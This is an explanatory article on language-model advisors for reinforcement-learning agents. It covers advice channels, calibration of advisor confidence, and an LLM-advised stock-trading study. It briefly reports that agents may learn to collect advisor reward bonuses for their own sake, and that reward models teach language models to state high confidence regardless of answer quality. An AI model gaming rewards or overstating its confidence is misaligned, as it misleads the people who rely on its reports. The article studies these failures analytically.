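# When a language model's advice conflicts with a reinforcement-learning policy

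## How language-model advice reaches a reinforcement-learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. This is slow, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to speed it up by attaching a large language model to the agent. The language model may already have learned from text that keys open doors, for example, which the agent would otherwise have to discover by chance. In such a system the language model is the *advisor*, and *advice* is any of its output that can affect the agent: an extra input, a suggested action, a plan or a score. The agent also has its own rule for choosing actions, and the advice will eventually conflict with it. The possible results of a conflict depend on where the advice enters the system.

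### The agent in the grid

DoorKey, a standard test task, is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A wall with a locked door divides a grid into two rooms. The agent must pick up a key, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square on the other side.

The *state* is the complete situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is and whether the door is locked. The agent sees only part of this. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Door Key*, the agent's *observation* is a window of 7 × 7 tiles, with three numbers for each tile, plus the agent's direction and a sentence stating the mission. The useful *actions* are turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up and toggle, which opens the door. *Reward* is the number the environment returns after each action. In DoorKey it stays at 0 until the agent reaches the goal,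 when it becomes 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so an agent that needs 40 of 400 allowed steps earns 0.91. An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), gives each action a a probability in each state s. Learning means changing these probabilities so as to raise the expected total of future reward,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

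where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.91 that lies 40 steps further on counts for about 0.61. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected G if the agent takes action a in state s and keeps to its policy from then on. For a competent agent that faces the locked door with the key in hand, toggle has a higher action value than turn left, because the turn only puts off the reward.

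*Exploration* means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know well. This is hard in DoorKey because the agent earns nothing for picking up the key or unlocking the door, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Even with bonuses for those two steps, learning can start slowly. In *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026) ran an agent without advice on a 4 × 4 puzzle of the same kind, and it reached the goal in 59 of 1,000 episodes. This result illustrates the slow start that an advisor is supposed to shorten, but it is poor evidence of what such an agent could eventually learn, because they used one random seed and updated the policy only once every 50 episodes.

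*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of two learning algorithms that recur in this work. PPO alternates between collecting steps with the current policy and adjusting the policy's probabilities over several passes through those steps. It clips the objective to remove any gain from changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction of its old value, typically 20%, in one round.

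*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of every action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action, using a random sample of stored past steps. The agent takes the highest-valued action, except for a share of moves that it chooses at random. A designer can therefore mix the advisor's probabilities with a PPO agent's action probabilities, while a DQN agent can weigh a suggestion against its action values.

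### Four places where advice can enter

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, built an advisor for an agent in a key-and-door grid. At each step the advisor receives a prompt containing the agent's position and direction, what lies directly ahead, the positions of the key, door and goal, the current subtask, and a request for the number of the best action. The advisor is BERT, an early, small language model that they trained further on 21,500 grid states labelled with the best action. On a 4 × 8 grid it picked the labelled action 90% of the time. It outputs a probability for each of the agent's five actions.

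Surveys classify the uses of a language model's output by the role the model plays. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator; Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, list agent, planner and reward; Pternea, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree*, list reward shaping, goal generation and policy function. For predicting what a disagreement will do, it is more useful to know where the advice enters the agent than which role the model plays. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2026) come close to classifying by point of entry in *Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that has not been peer reviewed. They separate modules that change the agent's state, its action probabilities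 and its learning target. They argue that experiments which remove one component at a time need this separation, because each kind of module introduces bias by a different route. Adding the case in which the agent asks for advice gives four *advice channels*.

The mildest way to give the agent advice is to turn it into numbers and add them to the observation, alongside the 7 × 7 window. At the start of training, the agent doesn't know what these numbers mean, and it has to learn from reward alone whether they help. If they don't help, or if the agent can work out the same thing from the grid, the policy may end up putting almost no weight on them, without anyone programming it to ignore them. Advice given this way is most useful when it contains a fact that is missing from everything else the agent sees. *LLM Augmented Hierarchical Agents* (2023) uses a grid of this sort, in which some rooms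 hold defective keys and the warning to avoid them appears only in the written goal.

A system can also mix the advisor's action probabilities with the policy's and draw the action from the mixture. If the advisor has a fixed share of 0.8 and assigns probability 0.9 to moving forward, the agent will move forward with a probability of at least 0.72, whatever its own policy has learned. Only a change in the advisor's share, called the *blending weight*, can alter that minimum. In the systems of Shoaeinaeini and Harrison and of Bhatta and colleagues, the weight depends on the advisor's own uncertainty, so a confident advisor still overrides the policy even after the policy has mastered the grid.

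In the reward channel, the advisor's output adds a term to the reward during training, such as a bonus for a step that it scores as progress. The agent receives no suggestion when it chooses an action. It learns from the altered reward, so the advice becomes part of the policy and remains there after the advisor is switched off. The agent may also learn to collect the bonus for its own sake. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison designed bonuses for the key and the door by hand. They expected the agent to use "pick up" and "open" in the wrong places, so they subtracted 0.02 each time it did.

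The last channel is the query, in which the agent, or a rule attached to it, decides in each state whether to consult the advisor. A second rule may decide whether to carry out the answer. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) includes both decisions in its general scheme of assisted learning. One reason to query less often is to save computation. Bhatta and colleagues' advisor, for example, runs BERT eight times for every action. The answer is often a plan, such as "get the key, then open the door", which covers many steps and may no longer fit if the situation changes.

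These methods descend from older work with human and machine teachers. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in 1950 and to John McCarthy's proposal of an "Advice Taker" in 1959. They also describe a five-step scheme from around 1980: obtain the advice, translate it into an internal form, make it usable, add it to what the system knows, and judge its value. The first working system received advice on a card game as hand-written program expressions. Later teachers used the same channels as today's language models. Bignold and colleagues describe an experiment in which the designers taught a simulated cyclist by giving it extra reward for riding towards its destination. Policy shaping, which Shoaeinaeini and Harrison adapted, combined the agent's action probabilities with a second set derived from a person's feedback. *Useful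 Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) let advice of any quality bias the agent's choices, but reduced its weight to zero before learning ended so that bad advice could not spoil the final policy. The language model replaces the person, who is expensive and cannot comment on thousands of steps, but the designer still has to judge the value of the advice.

### Conflict, and three ways for advice to go astray

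A *conflict* is a state in which the advised action differs from the one the policy would take without advice. Finding one requires knowing what the policy would have done. This is easy when the system mixes probabilities, because the policy's own probabilities are available before the mixing. It is also easy in the query channel, where the agent can record its choice before it asks. With an advice feature, the tester has to run the policy again on the same state with the feature blanked out. The reward channel is harder because the advice has already changed the policy, so the comparison needs a second agent trained without the advisor's bonus.

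Advice is *ignored* when changing or removing it doesn't change the agent's actions. An agent's actions can therefore match advice that had no effect on them. Suppose the feature reads "fetch the key" and the agent walks to the key. If a tester replaces the text with "go to the door" and the agent still walks to the key, the agent wasn't following the original advice.

Advice is *mistimed* when the agent applies it at the wrong moment or over the wrong time horizon. "Toggle" is correct when the agent faces the locked door with the key in hand, but useless two steps earlier, when it faces a wall. "Go to the goal" correctly describes the whole task, but an agent that treats it as the next step walks up to a locked door without the key. Corrections can also be mistimed because, as Najar and Chetouani note, they refer to the previous state. "You should have turned left" becomes bad advice if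 the agent reads it as an instruction for the current state.

Advice is *overridden* when the agent considers it but chooses another action. For example, an agent might add 0.1 to its value estimate for whatever action the advisor suggests. If the advisor suggests moving forward, which the agent values at 0.41, the bonus raises that estimate to 0.51. The agent still turns left, which it values at 0.63. It would have turned left without the advice too, so a single step like this can't distinguish overridden advice from ignored advice. The difference appears over many states, because the advice changes the agent's choice whenever its original estimate for the suggested action is lower than its estimate for the alternative by less than 0.1.

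### Four outcomes of a conflict

An agent is sometimes right to override its advisor. In one state that Shoaeinaeini and Harrison show, the advisor recommends moving forward into a wall, with an uncertainty score of only 23%. Turning away would have been correct, even though it would have counted as disobedience.

Here, an action is right if no other action in that state has a higher value under the best possible policy. In a small grid, a route planner can identify the right actions. If exactly one side of a conflict is right, there are four possible outcomes.

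| | The agent follows the advice | The agent does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, policy's own choice wrong | Success: the advice corrects the policy | Failure: the agent misses a correction |
| Advice wrong, policy's own choice right | Failure: the advice misleads the agent | Success: the agent avoids an error |

Some conflicts fall outside the table. The advice and the policy can both be wrong, or they can be equally good. If the key lies directly behind the agent, for example, two left turns are as good as two right turns, so it does not matter which the agent follows. Such ties can distort error counts. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison labelled their data assuming that each state has a single best action, so an equally good alternative can be counted as an advisor's mistake.

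Two of the four outcomes are successes, and one of them consists in not following. It is tempting to measure an advice system by how often the agent does what the advisor suggests, and the table shows why that number is uninformative alone. Let p be the share of conflicts in which the advice is right, h the share of right advice that the agent follows, and f the share of wrong advice that it follows. Then

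rate of following = ph + (1 − p)f

rate of correct choices = ph + (1 − p)(1 − f)

Two agents can each follow 10% of the advice they receive and differ widely in how often they choose correctly. If the advice is right in 10 of 100 conflicts and the first agent follows it only in those 10, that agent makes no mistakes. If the second agent's advice is right in 90 of 100 conflicts, but the agent follows only 10 of the 90 good suggestions and none of the bad ones, it chooses correctly in 20 conflicts.

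An advisor's overall accuracy does not determine p, because conflicts are not a random sample of states. An advisor might be right in 90 states out of 100, as BERT was in the labelled grid, while a trained policy is right in 95. If their errors never fall in the same state, and each state has one best action, they disagree in 15 states, and the advisor is right in 5 of them. The ideal agent would therefore reject the advice in two thirds of conflicts. If further training reduces the policy's errors to one state in 100, the ideal agent would follow the advice in only one conflict in eleven, although the advisor's accuracy has not changed.

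## Checking whether the advisor's confidence means anything

When an agent's policy conflicts with its advisor, the agent needs some way to tell whether to follow the advice. Many systems use a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that comes with each piece of advice. In the two grid-world systems described above, the score sets the blending weight. The score helps only if it tends to be higher when the advice is right, and a designer can test that before giving the score any control over the agent.

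### Three measures and ten pieces of advice

Suppose an advisor gives N pieces of advice. Piece i has confidence qᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the observed share of right answers, so about 70% of the advice given at 70% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the advice into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

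ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of pieces in bin m, accₘ is the share of them that were right, and confₘ is their mean confidence. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. *Discrimination* is how well the score separates right advice from wrong advice. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right piece has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong piece, with ties counting half:

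AUROC = P(q_right > q_wrong) + ½ P(q_right = q_wrong)

A value of 1 means that every right piece outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is what a coin toss would achieve.

Suppose the advisor gives ten pieces of advice, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten fall into one bin, so ECE is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.30. Each right piece adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong piece adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (0.06 + 3.24)/10 = 0.33. AUROC is 0.5 because all the confidence scores are tied.

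The obvious fix is to relabel all ten pieces of advice as 60% confident. This lowers ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24, but AUROC stays at 0.5. The advisor is now perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence score still doesn't distinguish the four wrong pieces from the rest. An agent that follows advice above 50% confidence would follow all ten, and one with a 70% threshold would follow none.

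Suppose instead that the six right pieces of advice have 90% confidence and the four wrong ones 80%. ECE rises to 0.38, the worst of the three cases, yet AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 85% separates the right advice from the wrong. A designer can repair this advisor's calibration by fitting a function that maps 80% to something near 0. Rescaling can't help the first advisor, because AUROC doesn't change when the order of the scores is preserved, and tied scores stay tied.

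Calibration error can therefore fall without the model getting much better at telling which attempts will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to act in a text-based household game and to state after each action how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. Before training, its mean stated confidence was 0.475, although only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. Training with four variants of a Brier-type reward cut the mean to between 0.08 and 0.16, and ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. As Hathidara points out, much of this came from the model learning how rarely it succeeds. A constant confidence of 0.057 would have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 ≈ 0.054, compared with Brier scores of 0.044 to 0.054 for the trained agents. The rise in AUROC over the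 first three steps, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, is better evidence of improvement.

### Where the score comes from

A language model writes text in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the advice is a single token, such as the number of an action, that token's probability can serve as the confidence score. With a classifier such as BERT, the score can be the highest probability it assigns to any action.

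*Normalised entropy* uses the whole distribution. For k actions with probabilities p₁ to pₖ,

H = −(Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ) / ln k

which is 0 when one action has all the probability and 1 when all actions are equally likely. The corresponding confidence is 1 − H. This is a measure of spread and need not match the chance of being right. If an advisor puts 0.9 on one of five actions and 0.025 on each of the others, H is about 0.29 and the confidence is 0.71. If such advice is in fact right 90% of the time, the top probability is perfectly calibrated and the entropy score is off by 0.19.

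The designer can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers, which works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. Small models do this badly without special training. In Hathidara's tests on recorded episodes from three text environments, the untrained model's stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58, and the entropy of the tokens it wrote was a better predictor in all three. In a separate probe, the model gave exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks. Training reversed this, so a score that passes its test before the model is retrained can fail afterwards. Stated confidence rose to between 0.68 and 0.85, while the entropy score fell to 0.40 and 0.43 in two of the environments, meaning that the model's token probabilities were now more certain on steps from failing attempts than on steps from successful ones.

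Token probabilities have a further problem when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that led to a different answer. The final answer changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability was again close to 1. The probability of the last token thus reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and is a poor measure of whether the reasoning is sound.

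The remaining methods run the model several times. In repeated sampling, the designer draws several answers to the same prompt and uses the share that agree as the confidence score. *Monte Carlo dropout* varies the network instead of the answer. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units on each pass, so that the network doesn't come to depend on any one of them. Designers normally disable it after training. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison leave it on and proceed as follows:

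1. Convert the description of the state into tokens.
2. Switch off a random 10% of the units in the dropout layers and compute a probability for each action.
3. Repeat this with a fresh random selection each time. Bhatta and colleagues use eight passes.
4. Average the probabilities of each action over all the passes.
5. Compute the entropy of the averaged distribution.

Averaging the passes reveals disagreement between them that a single pass can't show. Suppose half the passes give left a probability of 0.95 and right 0.05, and the other half give the reverse. Each pass looks confident, with a normalised entropy of 0.29, but the averaged probabilities are 0.5 for each action, with a normalised entropy of 1.

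The method cannot detect an error that every pass shares. The passes use the same trained weights with a tenth of the units missing, so if fine-tuning taught BERT the wrong action for some kind of state, all eight passes are likely to return it. Repeated sampling has the same weakness. For example, an advisor might be right in 95% of its samples for six states out of ten and in 5% of its samples for the other four, which gives an average accuracy of 59%. A majority vote over 101 samples would settle on the right answer in the six states and the wrong answer in the four, so it would be right 60% of the time. If each sample were instead an independent draw with 59% accuracy, the vote would be right about 97% of the time. Agreement among the advisor's samples would be just as high in the four bad states as in the six good ones.

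Measurements on language models support the same conclusion. When Yaldiz and colleagues drew 64 answers to each question, between 95% and 99.9% of the answers had a final-token probability above 0.99, whether they were right or wrong. This shows that the confidence recurs across samples, but they did not measure whether the wrong samples agreed on the same wrong answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model assess the same answer several times and averaged the stated confidences. The Brier score improved only modestly because most of the assessments were nearly identical.

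### The calibration results of the two BERT advisors

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison's 2024 system is now mainly of historical interest, but Bhatta and colleagues rebuilt it in June 2026 with the same kind of model, a fine-tuned BERT, and compared their calibration figures with the original ones. These are the results for the 4 × 4 grid.

| Advisor and confidence score | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination, as each paper measures it |
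|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, one pass, entropy | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 2024, one pass, top probability | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| 2024, dropout, entropy | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2024, dropout, top probability | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 2026, without dropout | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 2026, dropout | 0.20 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

In the 2024 results, using entropy instead of the top probability as the score cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.11, whereas repeated passes with dropout cut it by only 0.01. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison still credit dropout with the agent's higher return, based on one seed. They also attribute weaker learning in a 3 × 3 grid to greater overconfidence, but ECE was slightly lower there, at 0.14.

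Their discrimination figure is the share of wrong advice whose uncertainty exceeds 50%. It ignores correct advice, so a score that always reported 60% uncertainty would get a perfect 1.00. It also favours entropy, which gives a higher uncertainty than the top probability does for the same distribution. For one piece of wrong advice, entropy gave 67% and the top probability gave 38%, so only entropy counted as a success. Bhatta and colleagues define discrimination as AUROC. The 1.00 and the earlier 0.80 appear side by side in their table, but they measure different things.

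The Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.06 between the papers, but ECE worsened from 0.15 to 0.20. Higher accuracy could explain part of the Brier improvement, since fewer wrong answers mean fewer large squared errors. The later BERT picked the labelled action 99.17% of the time, against 90% for the earlier one. If 99.17% also holds for the states behind the calibration figures, overconfidence can account for less than 0.01 of the ECE, because confidence cannot exceed 1. Nearly all the error would then be *under*confidence, with a mean confidence of about 0.80 for advice that was almost always right. Bhatta and colleagues interpret their results as reduced overconfidence, which doesn't fit these numbers.

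It is unclear, though, which states they scored. Their table gives the same 99.17% for an agent with no advisor. At that accuracy, 1,000 states would contain about eight errors, so the perfect AUROC may depend on only a few errors, again from a single seed. Neither paper reports the Brier score of an advisor with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy, a simple benchmark that would be 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.008 at 99.17%. Both dropout systems do worse than this benchmark, unless their accuracy on the scored states was much lower than the headline figures. I would not take either table as evidence that dropout makes an advisor's confidence trustworthy.

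### How training can make an advisor overconfident

Much recent work on overconfidence concerns larger language models, which often go through reinforcement learning themselves before they are used as advisors. One common method uses a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, to score the language model's answers. PPO then adjusts the language model to raise the score. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested such reward models by attaching either a high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher score, even for answers that people had rejected. Training a language model to raise this kind of score teaches it to state high confidence whatever the quality of its answer.

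Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but its effect on the trained models varied by model and question set. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered common-sense questions directly, ECE improved from 0.21 to 0.17. The harm was clearer when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts also asked for a confidence score. On the same questions, ECE was then 0.22, and AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51. One of their remedies scores each answer with its confidence removed, then rewards high confidence only if that score is above a running average. This reduced ECE to 0.05, so stated confidence matched accuracy more closely on average. But AUROC was 0.58, so confidence was no better at separating correct answers from errors than before any reinforcement learning.

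*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses no reward model. The language model receives 1 for an answer that matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess is rewarded as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error receives the same 0 as an admission of ignorance. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. But the Brier score was also 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, and AUROC was 0.50, which is consistent with a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time. On six other sets of questions, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

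They then subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward. Under this rule, a wrong answer at 90% confidence earns −0.81 and one at 10% earns −0.01. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62%, while ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69. ECE was still 0.21 on the other sets of questions, so such a model's stated confidence may be unreliable on tasks it was not trained on.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns directly from labelled answers, gives better calibration than reinforcement learning but a smaller gain in accuracy. Yaldiz and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 500 training examples per task. On common-sense questions, the largest model started with 80.5% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.17. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy to 81.3% and lowered ECE to 0.06, while reinforcement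 learning raised accuracy to 83.8% and lowered ECE to 0.15. The starting model was already overconfident, giving most answers a probability near 1, and reinforcement learning did not remove that overconfidence.

This slightly favours the older kind of advisor, a classifier trained on labelled actions, if the labels cover the states the agent will meet. The evidence comes from question answering with models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it may not hold for a much larger current model advising in a grid or a driving simulator.

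### Greedy choices, and reasoning that doesn't reach the action

Language models also have decision-making habits that a confidence score may not reveal. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 models 50 presses to find the best button in a row of buttons with unknown average payoffs. With ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65% of them on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. The models did most of this exploration in the first ten steps, then kept returning to the best button they had found so far, which is what *greedy* means here. The smallest model also tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even if that action had a low payoff.

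In a second test, the 27-billion-parameter model had to calculate each button's value with a standard formula that balances the button's past payoff against how little is known about it, and then press the button with the highest value. It identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. Yet in 58% of all steps it reasoned correctly and still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. It reasoned correctly and pressed the button with the highest calculated value in only about 21% of steps.

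An advisor with this gap can therefore give a sound plan and a poor action in the same reply, so a designer who checks only the plan may still pass a poor action to the agent. Repeated sampling can also miss greediness, because every sample may favour the same familiar action. Schmied and colleagues measured actions but not confidence, so the link to miscalibration is an inference. Their results also complicate the case against reinforcement learning, because it reduced greediness in the smallest model, raising the share of buttons the model tried by 12 percentage points.

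### Checking an advisor on the states the agent will visit

Measuring an advisor's accuracy on its own training data can't replace testing it on the states the agent visits. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, for instance, collected training states by mixing random moves with a route planner's moves, then kept only the states in which the planner's move was taken. A half-trained agent visits a different mix of states. Several controls in the following procedure come from Hathidara.

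1. Run the agent without advice at several stages of training, save the states it visits, and note the task, the attempt and the step number for each. Include unfamiliar layouts if the agent will meet them later.
2. Mark every action that counts as right in each state, including ties. Where no route planner can supply them, try the advised action and the policy's own choice from the same saved state, finish the episode several times with each, and compare the returns.
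3. Query the advisor in exactly the form the agent will use. Record the action that reaches the agent and the number that will control it. If the system uses 1 − H, test 1 − H and not the top probability.
4. Compute accuracy, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, and report how many wrong answers they rest on. Compare them with a constant confidence equal to the advisor's accuracy. Keep the bins the same when comparing advisors, because ECE depends on them.
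5. Repeat the calculation on conflicts alone. An advisor can have a high AUROC overall because it is unsure in states where the policy makes the same mistake, and still be no help when the two disagree.
6. If the score is meant to predict the success of a whole attempt, check that it does more than track the step number. In Hathidara's recordings, step number and output length alone reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, above the trained confidence in two environments out of three. Look at the first few steps separately, and compare successful and failed attempts at the same task.
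7. Estimate the uncertainty of each result by resampling whole tasks. Steps from one attempt resemble each other, so treating 1,000 steps as 1,000 independent tests makes the result look far more certain than it is.
8. Measure the share of right advice among the most confident 10% and above any threshold the system will use. An acceptable average can hide errors at the top of the scale, where the agent is most likely to obey.

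If AUROC on conflicts is well above 0.5 but calibration is poor, you can fit a rescaling on half of the tasks and test it on the other half. If AUROC is close to 0.5, no rescaling will help, and the score should not determine how much weight the advice receives. The test needs repeating as the policy improves, because the states it visits and its conflicts with the advisor will change.

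## Giving the advice to the policy as an input

A designer who doesn't trust the advisor's confidence score can add the advice to the agent's observation and let training determine how much weight the agent gives it. The agent then doesn't have to follow a bad advisor, but it may never learn to use advice that would help.

### How a policy learns what a feature is worth

Advice can raise the agent's return only if it changes which action is best in some situation. Let o be everything else the agent observes and h the advice. The most an ideal agent could gain from the advice is

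value of advice = E[maxₐ Q(o, h, a)] − E[maxₐ Q(o, a)]

where Q(o, a) is the expected return of action a given o alone, Q(o, h, a) is the expected return given both, and E averages over the situations the agent meets. The value can't be negative, because an ideal agent could always disregard h. It is zero when the advice is *redundant*, meaning that the rest of the observation already settles the choice. In DoorKey, "the door is locked" only repeats a number in the tile window, unlike the warning about defective keys in the earlier example. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern for a related technique, in which the network has to predict a piece of information during training instead of receiving it. Such tasks help most when the information matters for the task and the agent can't read it off the current observation.

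A real agent also has to discover this value by trial and error. The simplest policy that could do so gives each action a score,

zₐ = wₐ·x + vₐh

and turns the scores into probabilities. Here x is the other inputs, and wₐ and vₐ are weights that the agent learns. After the agent takes action a, a basic policy-gradient method, the family to which PPO belongs, changes the weight on the advice by

Δvₐ = η × A × (1 − π(a|s)) × h

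where η is the step size and A is the *advantage*, the amount by which the result was better than the agent expected. Deep networks have many more layers, but the update for any weight attached directly to the advice still contains the factor h. The same is true of networks that learn action values, such as DQN.

The policy therefore learns slowly to use a small-scale feature. When the same advice appears again, its effect on the score has changed by Δvₐ × h. Since Δvₐ is itself proportional to h, this change is proportional to h², and advice of size 0.1 moves the score a hundred times more slowly than advice of size 1. Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, removes roughly one of the two factors of h, which still leaves learning about ten times slower. Putting the advice on the same scale as the other inputs before training fixes this.

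The update also shrinks when the agent does not need the advice. If it already acts well on its other inputs, results match its expectations, A averages zero, and the weight on the advice does not tend to grow. Advice that is rarely useful has a similar effect. *Select-to-Act* (2026) treats language instructions as partial hints, many of which apply only at one stage of a task. "Use the key on the door" matters in perhaps one step out of 40, so the other 39 provide no evidence of the instruction's value and may add noise to the weight.

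Errors in the advice reduce the weight an agent should give it. If a feature is the sum of a useful signal and an unrelated error of equal variance, the best linear predictor gives it half the weight it would give the clean signal, so an agent that half ignores such advice is behaving correctly.

Noise in the reward is harder to deal with because it determines how much experience the agent needs. If the outcome has standard deviation σ, an agent needs roughly 4σ²/d² independent trials to tell an average benefit of d from zero at about two standard errors. Suppose monthly advice adds an average of 1 percentage point to a stock trader's monthly return, which has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The agent would need about 256 months of advice, or 21 years, to detect the benefit. With much less, it may ignore useful advice or learn to rely on useless advice that happened to agree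 with the reward.

### Monthly strategies for a daily trader

Stock trading combines several of these difficulties. In *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, a master's thesis supervised by Vince Vella, Darmanin (2025) gave a trading agent advice from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Once a month the model read price indicators, company accounts, economic data, option prices and news about a stock. It then recommended *long*, a bet that the price will rise, or *short*, a bet that it will fall, and rated its confidence from 1 to 3.

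The agent trades daily. It is a double deep Q-network (DDQN), a variant of DQN that chooses the best next action with one copy of the network and values it with another, which reduces overestimation. Its observation is a 30-day window of opening, high, low and closing prices and trading volume, about 150 numbers in all. The advice adds one more:

τ = d × s

s = (confidence / 3) × C

C = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − H)

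The direction d is +1 for long and −1 for short, s is the strength of the signal, and H is the normalised entropy of the model's output. A short recommendation with confidence 3 and entropy 0.2 gives τ = −0.80, and a long one with confidence 1 and the same entropy gives τ = +0.27. Earlier variants used the direction alone, then direction and confidence as separate numbers. A shorter article on the same experiment explains that the product was chosen because it performed best and suited the network's input scale. The thesis, however, lists direction and strength separately.

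The entropy term is a doubtful measure of the model's certainty about the trade. Darmanin averages entropy over every token of the output, including the written explanation, so it partly measures uncertainty about wording. The final prompt's average entropy was also nearly the same for all six stocks, between 0.65 and 0.69. Those values would limit the strength to about 0.36 even at full confidence if they were put directly into the formula. Yet some signals for Apple had strengths above 0.8, so either those months were unusual or the formula uses entropy on another scale.

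The input pipeline may distort the advice further. Darmanin rescales all numerical inputs by their minimum and maximum over a moving window. If this includes τ, rescaling a window that contains two long signals of 0.8 and 0.3 turns them into 1 and 0. The network then receives the weak "long" as 0, the same value that a "short" gets in a window containing both directions.

There is also little advice to learn from. The thesis describes eight years of records and keeps 2018 and 2019 for testing, which leaves about 72 monthly strategies per stock. Training for 50 episodes replays the same 72 strategies, which gives the network more chances to memorise the months in which the advice was right, but no new evidence about whether the advice is generally good.

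### The results for each stock

The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, usually scaled up to a year. A higher ratio is better. The table gives the thesis's averages for 2018–2019 with the high-risk version of the prompt. Results for the two learning agents come from 25 runs per stock, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows the result of following the monthly strategies directly.

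| Stock | Agent without advice | Agent with advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.42 (0.23) | 1.21 (0.09) | 0.84 |
| Alphabet | 0.23 (0.37) | 1.16 (0.14) | 1.12 |
| Tesla | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.92 (0.22) | 0.87 |
| Microsoft | 0.99 (0.30) | 1.01 (0.21) | 0.50 |
| Apple | 1.42 (0.05) | 1.70 (0.04) | 2.09 |
| Meta | 0.15 (0.61) | 0.46 (0.70) | 0.77 |
| Mean | 0.64 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

The advised agent has a higher average than the unadvised agent on all six stocks. It also does better than following the language model's advice directly on four of them, but worse on Apple and Meta.

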